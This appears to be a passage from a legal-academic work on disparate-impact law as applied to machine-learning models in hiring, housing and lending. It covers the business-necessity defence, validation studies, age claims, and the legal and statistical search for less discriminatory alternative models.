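The U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) concerned a North Carolina paper mill that required workers to pass two general ability tests to enter its skilled lines of work. Black workers challenged the tests. Four months before the trial, the company hired a psychologist to find out whether the tests predicted job performance. For ten groups of jobs, he had supervisors compare workers two at a time and say which did the better job. He then checked these rankings against the test scores.

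In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer must use professionally acceptable methods to show that tests with a discriminatory effect are "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". The company had compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings, but the Court found this study inadequate. Scores matched rankings in some jobs but not in others, and most of the jobs studied were near the top of their lines of progression, although the company also tested applicants for jobs at the bottom. The supervisors had no stated criteria, so there was no way to tell what their rankings measured. Correlation has therefore been part of the defence from early on, but the Court also considered what the scores were correlated with.

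In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama defended its height and weight minimums by arguing that prison guards need to be strong. The Court rejected the defence because Alabama had not shown how much strength the job required or that height and weight correlated with it. The Court added that if strength mattered, the state could test for it directly. An employer whose model uses postcodes to estimate punctuality would face a similar objection.

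The Court also applied the defence leniently at times. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), it accepted the transit authority's refusal to employ people taking methadone for addiction, because the rule served "legitimate employment goals of safety and efficiency". When Congress told courts in 1991 to follow the decisions before *Wards Cove*, it endorsed both *Dothard* and *Beazer*. Members of Congress could not agree on a definition of business necessity, as the Third Circuit observed in *El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2007), so they restored "somewhat conflicting" case law.

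The same appeals court, the Third Circuit, had already adopted an unusually strict reading in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), a challenge to a fitness test for transit police in Philadelphia. The authority, SEPTA, required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which excluded about 90% of the women. The court held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job.

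SEPTA still won in 2002. In a study of twelve job standards, people who passed the run had success rates of 70% to 90%, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed it. The plaintiffs argued that a cut-off is not a minimum if some people below it can do the job. The majority thought an employer could insist on applicants who were *likely* to be able to do it. The dissenting judge pointed out that serving officers regularly failed the run with no demonstrable effect on public safety.

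In the 2007 case, Douglas El lost a job driving passengers with disabilities because of a forty-year-old murder conviction from when he was 15. He questioned eight SEPTA witnesses, and none could explain why the policy banned people for life for some offences and for seven years for others. The Third Circuit found this troubling but ruled for SEPTA without a trial. The court required a hiring policy to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks "accurately but not perfectly", and a criminologist had stated that people with old violent convictions remain at least somewhat more likely to commit violence than people with none. El had neither hired an expert nor questioned SEPTA's experts, and the court said the case would have been different if he had offered evidence rebutting them. An employer that bought a model carelessly can therefore still justify it later with a good study, and will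 probably win if the plaintiff doesn't rebut it.

Strict and lenient readings of the business-necessity defence can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose the imagined employer learns that 68% of people who score just above its 0.5 cut-off do the job well, compared with 62% of those just below. A court that requires only a significant correlation would accept the cut-off. It is hard to defend under *Lanning*, because most people just below it could probably do the job.

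But even the Third Circuit said in *El* that an employer may hire the applicant most likely to perform well over those less likely to do so. An employer with few vacancies could therefore defend the score as a way of ranking applicants instead of a minimum standard. This is in tension with the opinion's rejection of "more is better" reasoning, and the court did not explain how to reconcile the two.

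Courts have differed on what the business-necessity defence requires. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that courts were "all over the map", with some requiring a "manifest relationship" between the trait and the job and others a significant correlation with job performance. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026), the Justice Department now asks for even less, only a rational and non-arbitrary relationship.

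### Three kinds of validation

The Uniform Guidelines describe three ways for an employer to show that a selection procedure is related to the job: criterion, content and construct validation. Psychologists developed all three for conventional tests.

Criterion validation compares people's scores with a measure of their job performance. If a developer trained a model on supervisors' ratings, the employer can exclude some employees' records from training and check whether the model's scores match those employees' ratings. If the developer trained it to favour applicants who resemble past hires, the same check shows only that the model can imitate recruiters. The employer would need separate data on how those hires performed at work. A client of pymetrics would have been in a similar position, because the models learned to distinguish its current employees from random profiles rather than good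 employees from bad ones.

The Guidelines generally require a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even a very weak correlation can meet that standard in a large sample, so large samples help defendants as well as plaintiffs. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 between scores and performance is enough. If both follow bell curves, 50.6% of the people in the top half of the scores would be above-average workers, compared with 49.4% of those in the bottom half. With a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable for a hiring test, the figures would be about 60% and 40%. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts stop relying on significance here and ask whether the correlation is reasonable evidence of anything that matters.

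Content validation requires a selection procedure to be a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted firefighters' promotion exams as job related on this kind of evidence, which showed that the firm that wrote them had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and taken its questions from training materials. A model trained on past hires or ratings will rarely meet this standard, because the wording of a CV or the way someone plays a game is not a sample of the job. A tool that only checks CVs for experience the job requires has a better chance, but its user would have to show that the requirements came from a job analysis and that nothing else affected the grade.

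For construct validation, the employer names a trait, such as honesty, and proves that the procedure measures the trait and that the trait matters for important parts of the work. The Guidelines call this an "extensive and arduous effort". A model trained on past hires usually measures no trait that anyone has named, so the employer has no construct to validate. If supervisors rated staff for leadership and a model learned to predict the ratings, the employer would have to show that the ratings themselves measured leadership.

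### Where validation breaks down

A validation study can't detect bias in the measure it uses as its standard. Suppose 60% of the workers in each of two groups are good at the job. Supervisors recognise all the good workers in group A but overlook a quarter of those in group B, so they rate 60% of A and 45% of B as good. A model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would pass a study that treated the ratings as the truth. Barocas and Selbst warned that when the data are biased, there is often nothing unbiased to compare them with, and the model does well on standard tests of validity. Prejudiced supervisors would find it harder to distort sales or error counts, but they can still give one group worse shifts or more difficult customers.

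A study of current staff also provides little evidence about applicants below the cut-off, because employers see the performance only of people they hired. In *Lanning*, SEPTA had mistakenly hired one woman who had not met the running standard, and the dissenting judge treated her record on the job as evidence against the standard. An employer could collect such evidence deliberately by hiring a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants.

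Many employers will rely on a study that the vendor conducted elsewhere. The mill in *Albemarle* made a similar mistake within one company when it used results from some jobs to justify testing for others. Syracuse University's *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis* connect that mistake to a rule in the Guidelines, under which an employer may reuse a study for a different job only if an analysis of both jobs finds no significant differences between them. The Guidelines also do not allow a test's general reputation or its publisher's promotional literature to replace evidence.

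A vendor such as Workday is in a difficult position. If it says its tool predicts performance in much the same way at every customer, it supports the plaintiffs' argument that the tool is a single practice. If it says each customer's use is different, a study at one customer does little to justify using the tool at another.

An employer that retrains a model also needs fresh data to prove that the new version predicts performance about as well as the old one, even when the two versions produce similar scores. Suppose the old version's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance and 0.9 with the new version's scores. The new version's correlation with performance will probably be close to 0.3, but it could mathematically be anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.69, because the part of the scores that changed may have any relation to performance.

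An employer that uses a general-purpose language model to rank CVs may have no study showing that the model's rankings correlate with job performance, because the developer trained the model mainly to predict text. Duke Power was in a similar position, having adopted its job requirements without meaningful study of whether they related to job performance. The employer would have to run its own study, using the same instructions and settings as in real hiring, and repeat it when the supplier replaces the model. *El* suggests that the employer could do this after someone sues, but the results might not support its defence.

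### Whether accurate prediction should be enough

If none of these problems arises and the model does predict performance, Title VII "would appear to bless" much of this kind of data mining, as Barocas and Selbst concluded in 2016. An employer chooses an outcome, such as how long people stay, and courts seldom question the choice if it has some bearing on the job. The model predicts that outcome, since the employer would otherwise have no reason to use it. Criterion validation requires evidence of prediction, so the defence succeeds even if the model relies on facts that correlate with race.

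Testimony to the EEOC gave the example of Evolv, a firm that built tools to reduce staff turnover. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of who would quit. It left distance out because, in segregated cities, distance can be closely related to race, though the law probably did not require this. Barocas and Selbst thought that only a strict minimum-qualification standard would reliably catch faulty models, but that such a standard would "all but halt" data mining in hiring.

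In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim (2017) objected that the defence would be a tautology if a correlation were enough to prove that a model is job related. Data mining consists of finding correlations, so any reasonably constructed model would pass and the law would provide no check. Kim would require the employer to prove that the model is both statistically valid and substantively meaningful. Statistical validity means that errors, unrepresentative samples or badly chosen variables have not skewed the model's results.

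One of Kim's examples is a finding that employees who had installed a new web browser, instead of using the one already on their computer, stayed longer in their jobs. Some other quality may explain both facts, or the link may be a coincidence. Kim would not let an employer justify a model by correlation alone if nobody can explain what drives its predictions. She puts the burden on employers because they have better access to information about the model, and a rejected applicant could hardly audit hundreds of thousands of records.

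Kim is right that a correlation with the training label proves little, but current law demands more than the word "tautology" implies. *Albemarle* requires a link to important work behaviour, and a model that predicts recruiters' past choices or unexplained ratings doesn't automatically have one. Kim goes too far in arguing that the Guidelines are irrelevant to data mining because they rest on psychologists' standards for ability tests. The Guidelines cover every kind of selection procedure and require evidence about the actual job, which a careless user of a model won't have.

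Kim's requirement that a correlation be meaningful is harder to find in the cases. Employers have long defended ordinary tests by showing that scores correlate with job performance, without explaining why high scorers work better. *Dothard* gives her some support, since the Third Circuit read it to require that employers measure job-related qualities "accurately and directly". But her requirement would not settle whether employers may screen applicants by commuting distance. Long commutes plausibly make people quit, so the correlation is meaningful as well as accurate, yet such screening still disadvantages people whom housing discrimination has kept far from the jobs. Kim accepts that people who understand a model can still disagree about whether its use is justified.

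Later papers have tried to define the employer's burden more precisely. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, by Grimmelmann and Westreich, is a fictional court opinion about a model that predicts a legitimate goal but has a disparate impact. The court requires the employer to explain why the model's scores predict performance, not merely to show that they do. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* instead proposes testing whether the developer built the model around the essential functions of the job, as identified by a proper job analysis. This test would rule out a model trained on whatever data the employer happened to have. A judge is more likely to adopt it than the explanation requirement, because the Guidelines already make job analysis part of validation.

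The leading suits over machine-learning systems have not yet produced a ruling on this defence, though a less prominent case may have. *SafeRent* settled, the parties in *Huskey* were still gathering evidence in early 2026, and *Mobley* has not moved beyond the question of who may sue together. The defence normally comes up only once a plaintiff has evidence of a disparity, and few cases about software have reached that stage.

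### Age, housing and credit

The Supreme Court explained the ADEA's easier defence, "reasonable factors other than age", in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). Knolls had to cut jobs, so its managers scored employees for performance, flexibility and critical skills and added points for years of service. Of the 31 salaried employees it laid off, 30 were aged 40 or over. The Court held that the employer must prove that its factors were reasonable, but that the business necessity test does not apply in age cases.

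The employer also does not have to show that no less harmful option was available. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the city had given junior police officers larger raises to match what neighbouring forces paid. The Court said there may have been other reasonable ways to do this, but the city's way was not unreasonable.

An employer therefore doesn't strictly need to show accuracy in an age case, and showing it may not be enough. A 2012 EEOC regulation lists considerations relevant to reasonableness, including whether the employer applied the factor accurately, limited supervisors' discretion and assessed the effect on older workers. Courts no longer have to defer to that list, but if they find it persuasive, an employer that used a grading tool without ever checking its effect by age could lose even if the tool's grades were reasonably predictive.

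The factor must also be something "other than age". The Supreme Court held in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) that years of service are distinct from age, since a younger worker may have served longer. Years since graduation would be much harder to distinguish from age. If the age claims in *Mobley* reach this stage, Workday will still have less to prove than on the race claims.

Housing law is closer to Title VII. *Inclusive Communities* allows a defendant to keep a policy that is "necessary to achieve a valid interest", which the Court compared to business necessity. The interest can be broad. The Court mentioned traffic patterns and historic architecture as factors a zoning official might consider. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three-part test for housing and credit, with a "business justification" at the second step.

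In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule that would have protected a defendant whose model was "predictive of risk or other valid objective", as long as the inputs did not stand in for a protected characteristic. *Algorithmic Accountability* criticises this focus on accuracy for ignoring how courts have applied the doctrine. The final rule of 2020 kept a narrower defence for predictions, but a federal judge blocked the rule before it took effect. In 2023 HUD went back to an older standard, which required a practice to be necessary to a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest.

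*SafeRent* shows why overall accuracy can be the wrong measure. Credit history may predict late payment among tenants in general, so a study of all tenants could find a good correlation. That correlation would not justify using the score on people with vouchers, because credit history predicts late payment much less well for them.

Accurate prediction has come closer to satisfying the defence in lending than in other areas. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the official commentary on the credit regulation, under which the test was whether a practice met a "legitimate business need". The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women and minority applicants but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. A lender's model usually predicts default, which is close to what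 the lender cares about, whereas an employer's model often predicts a supervisor's opinion. The credit regulation has also been stricter than Title VII about keeping models valid over time. A lender that wants to use age in a scoring system has had to validate the system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically.

A model that predicts loan default can be accurate because it has found a substitute for a protected characteristic. Fagan imagines a bank whose model predicts default perfectly from two facts, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both facts lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by indicating divorce. The model still serves the bank's legitimate need to avoid bad loans, so the bank's liability would depend on whether it could predict default equally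 well from facts less closely tied to marital status.

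## Less discriminatory alternatives

A defendant that justifies its practice can still lose if the plaintiff demonstrates a less discriminatory alternative. For most of the doctrine's history, this third step mattered little because plaintiffs could seldom find out whether one existed and defendants had little reason to look. It matters more for trained models because a developer can easily produce and compare hundreds of versions. Federal age claims do not include this step, so in *Mobley* it could help with the race claims but not with the collective age claims.

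### What the law requires of an alternative

The 1991 Act refers courts to the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, when there was little of it. The Supreme Court had said in passing in *Albemarle* that a plaintiff could point to other tests "without a similarly undesirable racial effect" that would serve the employer's interest. Four Justices in *Watson* thought that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost mattered, but a majority adopted that view only in *Wards Cove*, a day after the Act's cutoff. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) trace this history in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* and infer that an alternative need not perform identically and that some added cost does not rule it out.

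The inference is reasonable, but courts have not consistently followed it. Some still ask for an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative. In *Ricci*, the firefighters' case, New Haven had weighted the written exam 60% and the oral exam 40%. A 30/70 weighting would have brought Black candidates within reach of promotion, but the Supreme Court saw no evidence that it was an equally valid way to choose officers. The EEOC's withdrawn 2023 document suggested the looser standard of "comparably effective". In housing, HUD declined in 2013 to require equal effectiveness, because many housing practices are hard to quantify. It asked only for evidence that the alternative was not "hypothetical or speculative". Gillis and colleagues note that HUD reaffirmed this position in 2023.

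The law on cost is just as imprecise. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), the Fourth Circuit said that avoiding expense is not a business purpose that can justify an otherwise unlawful practice. The First Circuit was less generous to plaintiffs in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), a challenge to police promotion exams, where the proposed alternatives were expensive and might not have reduced the disparity. Federal regulators have sometimes expected a defendant to give up revenue. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took action against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota for letting car dealers mark up interest rates, it listed three alternative policies in each case, all of which would have cost the lenders money.

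Title VII also requires that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative, without specifying when. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), another police promotion case, the Seventh Circuit took this to mean that plaintiffs must demonstrate a workable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it. On that reading, an employer that first learns of a better model from the plaintiff's expert and promptly switches to it has not refused, no matter how many people were rejected under the old model. A broader reading would treat continued use of a model after learning of a better one as a refusal. The narrow reading especially helps vendors that update often, because a vendor may retire a model before the plaintiff finishes building an alternative to it.

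### Why equally accurate models select different people

Many models can perform the same prediction task about equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose ten people apply for a job, five from group A and five from group B, and three in each group would do it well. A model that is right about eight of the ten makes two mistakes, and there are 45 pairs of applicants it could be wrong about. If one model wrongly advances someone from A and wrongly rejects someone from B, it advances four people from A and two from B. If another makes both mistakes in group A, one in each direction, it advances three from each group. Both models are 80% accurate, but the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second.

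A developer who compares models only on accuracy would find a less discriminatory one by luck. Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always another that has a smaller impact and is equally accurate, within a small tolerance that suits the context. They accept that the room for improvement shrinks as models get better, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute.

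*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many models are nearly as accurate as the best one. It treats a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions about N people, which gives 2 to the power N possible models. For large N, roughly B to the power N of them are within a given tolerance of the best accuracy, where B is 1 when the tolerance is zero and rises towards 2 as the tolerance grows. If B were only 1.05, a dataset of 1,000 people would have more than 10²¹ such models. Nearly all of them are less accurate than the best by the full tolerance, so a firm that allows a loss of one percentage point and picks one of these models at random should expect to lose the full point.

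### A search from start to finish

Gillis and colleagues searched for less discriminatory alternatives using three public datasets: 1994 US census records, used to predict income above $50,000; German credit records; and Boston-area mortgage applications. Their procedure illustrates how such a search works.

1. **Choose the measures.** They used the share of correct predictions for accuracy, and the difference in selection rates for disparity.
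2. **Train many candidates.** They trained five kinds of model with different inputs and settings, and added versions that used standard techniques for reducing disparity.
3. **Discard the weak ones.** They kept the most accurate 5% from each round of training, then dropped any model whose accuracy was more than 10% below the best. That left between 250 and 464 models per dataset.
4. **Test the rest on fresh records.** A model can do well on its own training data by memorising it, so they measured every candidate on records held back from training.
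5. **Plot accuracy against disparity.** Each model is a point on the graph. The best ones form a frontier, made up of the models that no other candidate beats on both measures.
6. **Choose from the frontier.** Moving along it means giving up some accuracy for a smaller disparity, and someone has to decide how much.

In the Boston data, the researchers started with a model that was nearly as accurate as the best but not on the frontier, and they found an alternative that was both more accurate and less discriminatory. They chose that starting point for illustration, so the result does not show how often lenders use such models. In the German data, the most accurate model was already on the frontier, and nearly eliminating the gap between men and women reduced accuracy by 4.5%. Techniques meant to reduce disparity produced some of the most accurate models in the study, apparently because the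 wider search found better models of every kind.

### Whether losing two good hires defeats the alternative

Suppose the employer in the statistical example, with 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, runs such a search and finds an alternative that also advances 400 people:

| | First model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced from A | 300 (30%) | 280 (28%) |
| Advanced from B | 100 (20%) | 120 (24%) |
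| Ratio of selection rates | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Would perform well, of the 400 advanced | 280 (70%) | 278 (69.5%) |

The alternative removes three-fifths of the gap between the groups and passes both the four-fifths rule and the usual significance test. The employer can reply that the alternative is not equally effective, because 278 is less than 280.

That reply is weak when the numbers are this small. In the simplest case, the two models disagree about only 40 people, because the alternative drops 20 from A and adds 20 from B. If 12 of the 20 dropped and 10 of the 20 added would have performed well, the difference of two is about 0.6 standard deviations, and the next batch of applicants could easily reverse it. The employer also has to estimate how the 20 people from B would have performed, since it never hired them. A court could fairly call the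 models equally effective even under the strict standard.

With a hundred times as many applicants and the same rates, the employer would lose 200 good hires, a difference of more than six standard deviations. The employer could then prove that the alternative was worse, and the case would depend on the legal standard. "Comparably effective" should cover a loss of half a percentage point, but "equally effective", read literally, would not. The employer might add that a bad hire is expensive. That argument is stronger in lending, where raising the default rate by half a percentage point on 100,000 loans means 500 more defaults.

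The alternative in this example uses a single cut-off, as federal employment law requires. There is a separate dispute, part of the constitutional challenge to the doctrine, over whether an employer discriminates by choosing a model *because* of its racial effect.

### How far a search can reduce the gap

A defendant may argue that the groups differ in how many good applicants they contain, so an accurate model must have a disparity. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. They score a model's usefulness as

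U = (share of good applicants advanced) − λ × (share of unsuitable applicants advanced),

where λ reflects how much the firm minds advancing an unsuitable person. A rule with no gap in selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists if and only if the model's score is no higher than

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (r₁ − r₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of good and unsuitable applicants, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of good applicants in each group, with r₁ the larger.

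Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants from A and 100 of the 500 from B would perform well, and λ is 1. Then U* is 1 − (500/1,100) × 0.10, or about 0.95. The employer's first model advances 280 of the 400 good applicants and 120 of the 1,100 others, so it scores 0.70 − 0.11, or 0.59. Only a model far more accurate than this one would face an unavoidable trade-off. But the proof assumes the rule-maker already knows who will perform well, and it allows some random decisions. It refutes the argument that no alternative can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could train one.

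Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. A defendant could cite this as a reason not to search. But they also showed that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If plaintiffs have to show a meaningful improvement, the hardness result gives defendants little protection.

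Dai and colleagues found an exact and fast method for a simpler version of the problem, in which the searcher may change each person's decision separately. They start from the most accurate model and, among the decisions based on its least certain predictions, reverse those that narrow the gap. On the German credit records (1,000 people) and a set of health records (184,308 people), this removed the gap entirely and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the census data (46,443 people), removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points.

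Those figures show what is possible under generous assumptions. The method uses group membership directly, relies on estimates of each person's true probability of success, and may yield a pattern of decisions that no ordinary training process would produce. Searches that used group membership only in the final comparison gave mixed results. On the German data, with a tolerance of two points, picking the fairest of 40 randomly chosen near-equal models would typically cut the gap by 46%. Random picking did little on the health data unless the researchers limited it to simple linear models.

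A change of model also changes many individual results. A model chosen at random from those within two points of the best one reversed the best model's decision for 12% of people in the German data, 7% in the census data and 5% in the health data. In the employer's case, at least 20 applicants from A lose a place they would have had. Those applicants, and the people from B whom the first model rejected, may find it hard to accept that another model would have advanced them.

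### Improvements that disappear on new data

A plaintiff's expert who has the employer's records can almost always build a model that looks better on those records than the employer's. In an extreme example from Laufer and colleagues, the employer has one set of records with known outcomes from before it deployed its model and another set from after deployment. The expert proposes a rule that selects exactly the good applicants in the first set and everyone in the second. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and shows no disparity on the second, but it is useless for hiring.

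No court would accept that rule, but a very flexible model can do much the same thing less obviously. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask how well a proposed alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants. If an employer with little data used a simple model and the plaintiff offers a huge neural network, the network may have better figures only because it has memorised the records. Comparing two models of the same kind carries much less of this risk.

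The plaintiff also has the benefit of hindsight. Suppose an employer chose between two models that looked identical during development, and two years of real applications then showed that the rejected model would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues think a court should rely on the data available before deployment to decide whether the employer did wrong, and on all the data to decide what the employer must do next. This division is sensible, though Title VII has a single test for both purposes and never mentions what the employer could have foreseen.

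They also tested whether a simple search could find models whose smaller gaps persisted on new records. They trained 10,000 versions of each model on the census and German credit data by resampling the training records or changing the random starting point. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and measured its gap on another. On the census data, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap was up to one point smaller and usefulness was slightly higher. For logistic regression, a simpler method, the gap was 1.7 points smaller, but usefulness was also lower. On the much smaller German dataset, where the gap was already small, no reduction was statistically significant.

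### What a plaintiff can show from outside

Instead of offering a new model, a plaintiff could point to a competitor's product or to a procedure that uses no model, such as the unscored review of voucher holders' records under the *SafeRent* settlement. But if the defendant argues that only a large model can do the job, she may need a way to show that a better one exists without paying to train it. Chien and colleagues identified the lack of efficient search methods as a serious gap in litigation. The complaint against State Farm, for example, raises the question of whether an equally valid way of processing claims would reduce the disparity, but does not identify one.

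*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a plaintiff to test for a less discriminatory alternative without training a model as large as the defendant's. She trains small models on a small sample of the defendant's data, penalising the gap between groups to different degrees, and traces the best trade-offs between accuracy and that gap (the frontier). She then fits a formula with seven unknown constants to project the frontier for a model as large as the defendant's. If the defendant's model is far from that projected frontier, a less discriminatory one should have been achievable. In principle, seven small models are enough to fit the constants. She would still need test data, a sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the defendant's model and training dataset.

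The formula depends on the strong assumptions that group membership shifts everyone's odds of success in the same simple way, and that the best models fit the data about equally well whatever the pattern. Cen and colleagues tested it only on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. When they relaxed one assumption, the curves still fitted fairly well. But they used 100 settings with three runs each, far more than seven models, and found that several different sets of constants fitted the same results.

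A judge who requires a non-speculative alternative could reasonably reject a projection from artificial data. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how courts will receive such a projection, but suggest that it could at least support a request for more access to the defendant's model and data. That use seems more realistic for now.

### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues would make the defendant do most of the searching for less discriminatory alternatives. They argue that a company cannot call its model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate impact. At the second step of a case, the company would therefore have to prove that it had made a reasonable search before deployment. The plaintiff could still offer an overlooked alternative at the third step.

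Before *Albemarle* introduced the third step, *Lorillard* had required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose as well with less racial impact, and three other appeals courts had followed it. The Uniform Guidelines make a reasonable search for alternatives part of validating a test. *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) concerned a strength test that Dial had introduced at an Iowa meat plant to reduce injuries. The share of women among new hires fell from 46% to 15%. The Eighth Circuit said that Dial's burden included showing that other safety measures could not produce the same result.

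Under the proposal, a company would need four processes: one for collecting or estimating applicants' group membership, one for measuring disparities before and after deployment, one for searching for less discriminatory alternatives, and one for deciding when to adopt the alternatives it finds. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. A company that could not show that it had these processes would fail the test automatically. Even with them, a company would still have to show that it took reasonable steps, and more would be expected of it if the disparity was large. It could not count money already spent on the old model as a cost of switching.

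Much of the search for less discriminatory alternatives would take little extra effort, because developers already compare many versions of a model for accuracy and could compare their disparities at the same time. Developers may not need new data even to change the outcome a model predicts. In a study of American tax records, researchers reduced disparities by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a taxpayer had cheated.

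The main legal difficulty is that the 1991 Act requires the plaintiff to demonstrate an alternative. If the employer must disprove alternatives at the second step, the third becomes nearly redundant. When HUD left the burden with plaintiffs in 2013, it gave the related reason that neither side should have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues partly avoid this objection, since a company can prove that it searched without proving that nothing better exists. A court could rely on *Dial* to adopt their reading, but that would stretch the Act's text. An agency or legislature could impose a duty to search more directly, although the federal agencies that Black and colleagues hoped would do so have since turned against disparate impact.

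They also suggest that a plaintiff could use as evidence a better model that the company found during development and rejected. But in experiments by Laufer and colleagues, the version with the smallest gap during the search was also the best on new data between 30% and 73% of the time in the census data, and less than 2% in the German data. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later looks fairer. Courts should judge the choice by the figures the company had at the time, because otherwise companies will learn not to search.

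### The monitor and Upstart

The best-documented search for a less discriminatory alternative to a real lending model ended in a disagreement over the same question that the two lost hires raised. Upstart assesses loan applicants using machine learning and unconventional information about them. After an advocacy group reported that Upstart might charge graduates of a historically Black university more, the company agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model.

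The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than non-Hispanic white applicants, and that the difference was statistically and practically significant. It then looked for alternatives by trying different combinations of the model's existing inputs and adjusting its settings. It judged them by Upstart's own measure of performance, which reflects the risk that a borrower will default or repay early. Because any estimate of that measure is uncertain, the monitor calculated a range around the original model's result and treated alternatives within the range as serving the same purpose. Black and colleagues recount that the monitor found several alternatives with smaller disparities. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it.

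The monitor was right that a lender should not reject an alternative over a difference too small to measure, but its range can also excuse a loss that is real. In the hiring example, the 95% range around the first model's 280 good hires runs from about 262 to 298. An alternative with 263 good hires would fall inside it, although the employer would lose 17 good hires. If the two models disagreed about only 40 people, a direct comparison of those people would show that the loss was almost certainly real. A small test sample makes the problem worse because it widens the range, so more alternatives qualify. Comparing the models on the same applicants would be fairer to both sides.

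The search took most of two years even though Upstart cooperated, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. A plaintiff facing a hostile defendant would probably take longer.

### How lenders search in practice

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders handle discrimination in their models. They recruited many of the interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

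Most interviewees who described a search used "drop-one" analysis, in which they removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked the disparity. This can easily miss a good alternative, because removing two inputs together may reduce a disparity far more than removing either alone, as in the earlier example with postcodes and employment gaps. A few interviewees described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within one or two percentage points of the best, a rule under which the employer's alternative would qualify.

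Other modelling teams would have rejected it. One interviewee said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in their performance score as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it, yet refuse to accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A plaintiff could use that inconsistency, because it is hard for a company to call a loss unacceptable if it routinely tolerates the same loss for other reasons.

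Many lenders keep race and sex data away from the people who build the models because they fear disparate treatment claims. Some modellers learn only that their model failed a test and must be changed. One lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates disparities but limits how often they can use it, so that they cannot work out applicants' race by repeated testing. These precautions make the search for less discriminatory models slower and less likely to succeed.

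Business executives ultimately decide whether to adopt an alternative, and they can accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Interviewees said they searched for alternatives mainly because government examiners expected them to, and worried much less about private lawsuits. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which weakens that motive. One lawyer also warned that testing without a legal requirement can create legal risk. A lender's search records may list alternatives that it tested on its own data and rejected, and a plaintiff who obtained those records would have much less to prove.

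## How plaintiffs get the data they need

A rejected applicant sees only her own result. Everyone else's results are in the employer's records, often on the servers of the vendor that supplied the model, and the vendor knows how it trained and tested the model. American courts let each side demand relevant documents and data from the other through discovery. But a defendant will normally ask the judge to dismiss the case before discovery begins, so the applicant needs enough facts of her own to make her claim plausible.

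Mobley needed two complaints and nearly seventeen months to plausibly allege a specific practice, a disparity and a link between them. Judge Lin relied on the number and timing of Mobley's rejections and his allegation that Workday's AI learned from biased data. Mobley could not tell from an application page whether an employer had switched on Workday's AI features.

### Evidence available without a lawsuit

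Applicants' own records are the easiest evidence to get. An applicant who saves each vacancy notice, CV and rejection email can show that an employer rejected her within an hour of her application, in the middle of the night, which means the decision was probably automated. But a quick automated rejection is not evidence of a disparity, because a simple rule can reject people just as fast, such as one that screens out anyone who says they lack a required licence.

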